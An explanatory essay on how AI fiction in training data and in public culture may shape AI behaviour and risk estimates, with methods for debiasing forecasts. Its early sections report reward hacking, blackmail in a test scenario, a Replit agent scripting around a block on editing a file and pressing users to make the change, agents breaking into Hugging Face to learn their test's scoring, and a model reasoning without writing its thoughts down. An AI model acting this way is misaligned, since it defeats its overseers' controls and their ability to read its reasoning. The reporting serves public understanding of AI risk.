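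The group also discusses an experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Training a model on fake documents saying that Claude often did this made the model more likely to do it. The tendency dropped sharply after even simple post-training, as long as that training targeted the model's behaviour and not just the format of its answers.

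When Tice and colleagues gave their four models the same post-training, the results partly supported this view. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary web text, possibly because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has learned to recognise. But the benefit of training on text about well-behaved AIs lasted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Other experiments found that adding bad examples only towards the end of pretraining could also have a lasting effect, so the timing of stories in training may matter as well as their number.

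Those models were small, and their post-training left out reinforcement learning, the kind that AI Futures Project expects to matter most. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The group thinks that reinforcement learning on a huge scale will itself create motives, such as a drive to succeed that leads a model to treat every rule as an obstacle. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that kept trying to edit an important file after people had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get round the block and then tried to talk users into making the change. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored seem to have had a similar motive, and it is hard to see how science fiction contributed to either case.

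Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents about the constitution survived a round of reinforcement learning. But that round was designed to make the model less harmful, and they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

It is also unclear how far the benefits of post-training extend. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like the blackmail test, it did better on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. This weakens the argument that post-training will outweigh the influence of fiction, because a model in a situation that post-training didn't prepare it for may fall back on what it learned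 in pretraining. Training on kind stories could fail in the same way. The researchers did see improvements in situations quite unlike the stories, though they could test only a limited number.

### How much this should change an estimate

If fiction helps to cause hostile behaviour, the existence of a film about hostile AI is some evidence about whether AI will be hostile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile in a world without stories about robot uprisings and a 12 per cent chance in a world with them. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely would put the chance of hostility at 11 per cent, then raise it to 12 per cent on learning that *The Terminator* exists. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, the same as for the slightly informative film in "Why a story is weak evidence about the future".

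People already know that such stories exist, and one more film adds almost nothing to what models read. Whether someone should adjust her estimate for the stories as a whole depends on how she reached it. If she worked it out from a theory about goals and resources, she may have left out the influence of training text and could reasonably adjust for it. If she relied on tests of real models, those models had already learned from the stories, so adjusting for them would count their effect twice.

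The adjustment might not be upwards, either. Models also learn from stories about friendly robots, and in the largest count of films, AI is the villain in only about half. Developers can also change the balance by filtering out stories about evil AIs, labelling them as bad examples or adding better stories. According to Transformer, one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore setting up a publishing house for AI fiction for this purpose.

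Fiction also affects the roles a model plays more than the motives it acquires in other ways. A model that blackmails Kyle because his emails read like a thriller might stop if someone gave it a different name or rewrote the scenario as a dull memo. A model that has learned from millions of rewarded tasks to overcome any obstacle would probably still be dangerous after either change. The first behaves like a hostile AI, at least while the scene lasts, while the second is closer to an indifferent one. So even if stories make hostile behaviour somewhat more common, we could still learn very little from them about the danger that most worries people who study AI risk. Researchers often try to tell such cases apart by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better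 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

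## How researchers and policymakers can correct for the bias

Someone who suspects that films have raised her estimate of the chance that AI will be hostile would have to guess how far to lower it. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that people can undo an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they notice it and know its direction and size, which they often don't. In experiments from the same period, Richard Petty and Duane Wegener found that people who try to correct for a bias rely on their own theory of how it works, and sometimes end up with the opposite bias.

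It is safer to set the old estimate aside and make a new one without drawing on fiction. Psychologists have tested most of the steps involved, but on topics such as politics, the death penalty and car repairs rather than AI's motives.

### Where the estimate came from

Suppose an official in a technology ministry thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that advanced AI will be hostile. She starts by listing everything she can remember that might have led her to this figure: the *Terminator* films, *AI 2027*, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and a worried colleague.

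Suppose a policymaker lists what has shaped her view of advanced AI, and the list includes films, the scenario *AI 2027* and a colleague's opinion. She crosses out the films. *AI 2027* gives reasons and probabilities as well as a plot, so she can keep the reasons. The colleague's opinion is only as good as its basis. If he has seen the same films and read the same scenario, she would be counting them twice.

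This method depends on how well she remembers her sources. In the Budapest interviews, most of the students who said science fiction hadn't influenced them had brought it up themselves. Crossing out a source also doesn't cancel its effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint when asked about the fire. They did so less often if the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

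If the same holds for films, the official needs something to replace *The Terminator*'s explanation of why a machine would turn on people. The argument about resources could replace it. So could the argument that companies will want AI workers that stop when told to, though that is a reason to doubt that machines would turn on people.

### Which motive the evidence supports

Next she defines the motive. The argument about resources and the Hugging Face break-in both point to indifferent AI, so very little on her list supports a 30 per cent chance of hostile AI. Her total probability of harm may hardly change, but much of it should move from hostile AI to indifferent AI.

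Researchers and policymakers should say which systems a prediction covers and by what date it should come true. "AI will be hostile" could refer to one chatbot next year or to every superintelligence ever built, and the first claim is much easier to check.

A definition can be too strict. If "hostile" requires hatred, even Skynet might not qualify. Real systems may also have several motives at once, as some of the Hugging Face agents did. The official can add a category for mixed or unclear motives, as long as she doesn't use it for every case.

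### Outcomes missing from the list

People give too little probability to possibilities that nobody has mentioned. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was the cause. Some people, including experienced mechanics, got a version with several major causes missing. They should have moved all of the missing causes' probability to the branch labelled "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

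A person whose ideas about AI's future come from films will think of robot wars and perhaps a few loyal androids, so she has to deliberately add outcomes that would make dull films. These include the sudden extinction Bostrom describes and a century in which AI does the accounts and few things go wrong.

However, adding outcomes can cause the opposite problem. The best evidence comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2017; first published in 2005). Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected predictions from experts on politics and economics. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were generally better forecasters.

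Tetlock then gave some of the experts a scenario exercise like those consultants sell to businesses. One question was whether Canada would break up. The economist Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the experts' probabilities initially added up to 100 per cent, as they should. Tetlock then divided the question into detailed combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and bad feeling between the provinces. When the experts rated these separately, their probabilities added up to 158 per cent on average, and the foxes' added up to 209 per cent.

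Each scenario was persuasive on its own. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Tetlock writes that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and that it becomes hard to keep the other possibilities in mind (quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2006). The exercise also led experts to assign higher probabilities to events that didn't happen. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the odder scenarios. The foxes' willingness to take each one seriously, normally a strength, made their forecasts worse.

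An official who reads five well-written AI scenarios may end up believing each one is more likely than she previously thought, even though some of them rule each other out.

### An estimate that adds up to 170 per cent

Suppose an analyst defines five outcomes for advanced AI so that exactly one will happen. He reads a scenario about each outcome and estimates its probability before reading the next. His estimates add up to 170 per cent, so he divides each by 1.7 to bring the total to 100.

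| Outcome | Separate rating | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | 30% | 17.6% |
| Harm from indifferent AI | 35% | 20.6% |
| Human misuse of AI | 30% | 17.6% |
| Mixed results | 45% | 26.5% |
| Broad benefit | 30% | 17.6% |
| Total | 170% | 100% |

Rescaling the analyst's ratings to add up to 100 per cent lowers hostile AI from 30 per cent to about 18. This makes his numbers consistent but doesn't correct for the influence of the films he has seen, because every rating shrinks by the same proportion and hostile AI remains exactly as likely as broad benefit. He can't tell from the rescaling whether films raised his rating for hostile AI. If they had tripled it from 10 per cent to 30, removing their influence and then rescaling would have given about 7 per cent.

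The result also depends on how he divides the possibilities. If he had split hostile AI into robot armies and a hostile computer network, and rated each at 25 per cent, his ratings would have totalled 190 per cent. Rescaling would then have put hostile AI at about 26 per cent, even though he had learned nothing new about AI.

Tetlock's experts had the same problem. According to Collins, adjusting the foxes' figures to add up to 100 per cent did not restore their original accuracy and left them no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

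The analyst could instead start with the broadest question and divide the answer. He might estimate a 50 per cent chance of serious harm of any kind, with AI's own conduct the cause in three-fifths of cases and a hostile AI involved in one-fifth of those. That makes 6 per cent, and the probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent. But, as with the car diagram, he may forget whatever he doesn't list. The gap between 6 and 18 per cent gives him some idea of how unsure he is.

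### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be unbiased does very little. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting the opposite. People usually find the study they agree with better designed, and become more convinced that they were right. Asking the students to be as fair as possible made no difference. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

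To apply this to AI, a reader who treats a model's break-in as strong evidence that AI will be hostile can ask whether she would have treated a refusal to break in as equally strong evidence that it will be benevolent. If she would have called the refusal a fluke, or said the model was behaving well only because it was being tested, she should be as critical of the break-in. A reader who expects AI to be kind can ask the same question in reverse.

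Trying to imagine too many alternative outcomes can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Thinking of ten was hard, and people who struggled to do it considered the real outcome more inevitable. Good AI futures are already hard to describe because of the imagination gap, so someone who tries to list ten might conclude that AI is bound to go badly. Listing two or three is probably enough.

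Researchers and policymakers can also ask what would happen if their whole view of the subject were wrong. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts almost always calculated the odds as if their own understanding of the world were correct. Suppose the official is 70 per cent confident that the argument about resources applies to real AI systems. If it does, she gives indifferent AI a 40 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and if it doesn't, 5 per cent. Her overall estimate should be 0.7 × 40 plus 0.3 × 5, or about 30 per cent, rather than the 40 per cent she would give if she forgot that the argument might fail.

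### Finding a fair base rate

Simple statistical rules, such as expecting recent trends to continue, predicted events better than Tetlock's experts did. Someone who knows little more than how often an outcome happens should start from that figure.

There is no base rate for hostile superintelligence, and the available substitutes imply different probabilities. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, which might suggest a chance close to zero, but if one had, nobody would be alive to observe it. Other animals have often done badly when a more intelligent species arrived, which suggests a much higher chance. Because the choice of comparison can produce almost any estimate, an estimate based on only one comparison deserves suspicion.

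Base rates are more useful for narrower questions, such as how often a model keeps attacking a target after learning that the target is real. Anthropic could measure that rate by rerunning its test.

People can learn to use base rates better. In a large American forecasting tournament, volunteers received less than an hour's training a year in either probability or scenario development. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says the evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions is generally weak, and calls this training a rare exception. The scenario training included an instruction to make probabilities add up to 100 per cent, which may be why scenarios didn't harm these forecasters as they had the foxes.

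Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year or so. Forecasts about AI's motives may take decades to check, and expertise is a less reliable guide over such periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than other forecasters did, but not changes to national borders. Nobody yet knows whether specialists will be better at predicting AI's motives.

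### Methods for groups

An institution can average several people's estimates. According to Collins, the average forecast among Tetlock's hedgehogs was more accurate than 95 per cent of the individual ones, because extreme mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. The average fox forecast beat about 70 per cent of foxes. But averaging won't remove an error that everyone shares. If all the members of a committee grew up with *The Terminator*, their average may be as distorted as their individual opinions, and it will look more authoritative.

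Getting people who disagree to work together could help correct for shared assumptions. Tetlock and colleagues propose collaborations in which rival camps agree in advance on what each expects to happen, stake their reputations on it, and keep score. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Tetlock et al., 2025) describes an attempt at this. One group of participants was worried about AI and the other was sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 per cent to 20, while the sceptics' was still around 0.1 per cent.

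If films had caused much of the disagreement, and argument were good at correcting their influence, we might have expected the two groups to move closer together than they did. Perhaps films had little to do with the disagreement, or argument doesn't correct their influence well, but the collaboration wasn't designed to test either explanation.

### Commissioning scenarios

A ministry that commissions a scenario should also ask for a separate document explaining what goals the AI has, why it would have them, which test results or incidents support these claims, and what evidence would count against them. Officials can then check whether the case for the AI's behaviour is convincing without the plot. An author could still choose an exciting ending and invent reasons for it afterwards, so a sceptical reviewer should see the document before anyone sees the story.

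It is also worth commissioning several scenarios that differ mainly in the AI's motive. For example, four could be about the same AI running the same electricity grid:

- It cuts off a city to force the government to obey it.
- It cuts off hospitals because its instructions were to minimise costs.
- It works as intended, but criminals take control of it.
- It prevents a blackout that human operators would have missed.

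All four scenarios have some drama, so readers are less likely to favour one simply because it is the only good story. Comparing them would also show whether the same safeguard, such as a manual switch, works in each case.

Officials should write down their own probabilities before they read the scenarios, and people who did not write the scenarios should make the final estimate. Otherwise the scenarios may distort the ministry's estimates, as in Tetlock's experiment. Readers may also assume that four scenarios are equally likely. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people tend to spread probability evenly across the categories they are given, even when the categories are arbitrary. The grid scenarios are for testing plans, and the ministry should say on the cover that their number has nothing to do with how likely each one is.

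### Survey questions that don't suggest a film

Policymakers also rely on surveys, which can easily remind people of films. Words such as "takeover", "rogue" and "uprising" suggest a plot, as does a picture of a metal skeleton. Even neutral wording can be ambiguous, like the question from Cave and colleagues about computers becoming "more powerful than us". Notes from a later Royal Society workshop, *How we talk about AI and why it matters*, point out that the same terms have different meanings and effects in different communities, so a question that seems clear to engineers may be unclear to everyone else.

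A survey about an AI more capable than humans could describe hostile, indifferent and benevolent motives in plain words, and ask people to divide 100 chances among those three and "none of these". Making the answers add up to 100 avoids the analyst's problem. The survey should offer the options in random order, let people say they don't know, and leave questions about films until the end, since Young and Carpenter found that asking about films first may have changed some fans' answers. It should also ask separately what people can imagine and what they expect, as Vicsek and Pinter did.

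Many respondents will never have thought about an AI that does harm without meaning to, so they will partly learn the idea from this question's description of indifferent AI, which is supposed to measure it. Researchers could give half the sample an open question instead and compare the results. Removing every alarming word from a survey would be a mistake. AI agents have broken into companies' computers, and survey questions about such incidents should describe them plainly.

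### Proposals for different stories

All these methods take the supply of stories as given. Several organisations would prefer to change it.

The 2018 Royal Society report rejects controlling public narratives as "neither achievable nor desirable". Its main recommendations are to communicate uncertainty honestly, widen the range of stories and storytellers, and give the public more chances to discuss AI with researchers. The first draws partly on the history of nuclear power, whose supporters promised too much and lost public confidence when they failed to deliver. Workshop participants wanted storytellers to consider how to create excitement without adding to hype, though the report offers no tested method for doing so.

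It also suggests new images for AI, such as bee and ant colonies, octopuses and large organisations. These could make indifferent AI easier to picture, since ants, for example, can strip a kitchen of food without any hostility towards the people who live there.

A wider range of authors would be good for other reasons, such as reducing the stereotypes about women and race that the report criticises. But it might not change the motives of fictional machines much, since new authors would also need conflict, an audience and someone to pay for the film. The report is surprisingly optimistic about money, because one successful film with an unusual AI could lead studios to make many more, and streaming services have made it easier for cheaper productions to find viewers.

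Jennifer Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 about which AI stories were missing. The scholars thought existing stories tended toward extremes, and many wanted stories about ordinary uses of AI in medicine, education, farming and the arts. Chubb and colleagues call for realism. Vicsek and Pinter agree that stories are missing, but they want more ambitious visions of a good society.

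The interviews show how hard it is to decide which stories are realistic. Almost all the scholars thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and some suggested stories about software that waters the grass or controls the heating. If a ministry had commissioned such stories in 2020, they would have prepared the public very poorly for the break-ins of 2026. The study also recorded what experts believed about stories but didn't test whether different stories would change anyone's mind.

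### Worldbuilding and backcasting

The Future of Life Institute has been paying people to imagine better futures. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the programme, says people can't steer towards good futures they haven't imagined. The institute's worldbuilding competition asked teams to describe a plausible, positive world in 2045. According to Scientific American, one entry had a central AI that distributes goods fairly, and another had digital nations without territory. The institute has also worked on a free course and helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI.

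The winning script in the first television contest is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and a rare murder upsets the residents. It suggests that a story about a benevolent AI can be dramatic if the trouble comes from something other than the AI. It also shows how hard it is to write a story without trouble, even for a contest that rewards hopeful ones.

It is unclear whether such stories would change what people expect. Like *Robot and Frank*, they might make the technology easier to picture without changing much else.

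Vicsek and Pinter favour backcasting, in which people agree on a future they want and then work backwards to find the steps that would lead to it. A group might want a 2045 in which hospitals use AI for diagnosis and patients can still get a human opinion. Hospitals would then have to keep training doctors to make diagnoses in the 2030s, and someone would have to pay for the training places. A law might also have to guarantee the right to a second opinion before the first hospitals cut staff. The result is a list of specific decisions, some of which have to be made soon.

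In a 2025 study, experts who used backcasting came up with "entangled AI", a vision of AI closely connected with well-being, nature and justice. Vicsek helped conduct that study, so her recommendation isn't independent. She and Pinter acknowledge that such exercises mostly stay in academic workshops, and they want media companies, schools and governments to spread the results.

Backcasting has a more basic limitation in correcting the bias about motives, because participants consider what AI should do for society rather than what an AI might come to want. The hospital group could plan for twenty years without asking whether the AI will cooperate. A facilitator could fix this by asking the group to explain how people would know that the AI was benevolent and what they would do if it wasn't. Even then, a good plan is weak evidence that anyone will carry it out.

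### Who chooses the hopeful stories

Entrants in worldbuilding contests assume a good outcome because the rules require it, so a hundred prize-winning stories about benevolent AI would show only what the judges asked for.

There is some evidence that hopeful suggestions can mislead people about an AI's motives. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, who told Scientific American that he would like to see more hopeful science fiction, helped run an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot about mental health. The researchers first told some participants that the chatbot cared about them, some that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motives. All of them used the same chatbot, but those who were told it was caring found it more trustworthy. This effect could be useful in a therapist's software, but it would be dangerous if the system really were manipulative.

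The people who commission stories may want the public to feel a particular way. The Royal Society's launch statement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), says that more diverse portrayals are needed "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That goal conflicts with accuracy if the technology doesn't deserve confidence. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives* lists Boeing and UNESCO among the project's collaborators. Cheltenham Festivals, an arts charity, held a summit on how society should imagine and discuss AI, with participants from government, the intelligence services and industry.

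This doesn't mean that these organisations set out to mislead anyone. People who build or regulate AI know things that novelists don't, but they also have their own interests. Vicsek and Pinter warn that positive visions could whitewash the agendas of technology companies, and that a future described as good for all humanity may mainly suit wealthy people in rich countries. The 2018 report recommends research into who benefits from particular AI stories.

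A funder could reduce the risk of just buying optimism by publishing its brief, letting people outside the industry choose the winners, and paying for stories with different motives and endings. It should also not interfere with the writers' work afterwards. Some of the stories would probably be bleak, which would be a reasonable sign that the funder had avoided this risk.

### The cost of correcting too far

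A warning about science fiction does more harm than the films if it persuades someone to dismiss a real danger. People who give such warnings tend to assume that scepticism carries no risk.

The damage from a wrong estimate depends on the decision it informs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs £5 billion and would prevent a disaster costing £100 billion, so it is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 5 per cent. If the true chance is 10 per cent but a ministry overcorrects for bias and estimates 1 per cent, it saves £5 billion and exposes the country to an expected loss of £10 billion. If the true chance is 2 per cent but films have raised the ministry's estimate to 15 per cent, it spends £5 billion to avoid an expected loss of £2 billion. In this example, the net expected loss is £5 billion from overcorrecting and £3 billion from the original bias.

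If a disaster would cost £1,000 billion, the safeguard would be worth buying at any probability of disaster above 0.5 per cent, and neither mistake would change the decision.

Existing evidence does not support a large correction in the typical case. In the media experiments, one story had only a small effect outside the laboratory, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. Decades of films may have a larger effect, but nobody has measured it. An official who cuts her estimate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent because of *The Terminator* is assuming a much larger effect than anyone has found. If she has rebuilt the estimate from arguments and observations and still gets about 30 per cent, she has no reason to cut it.
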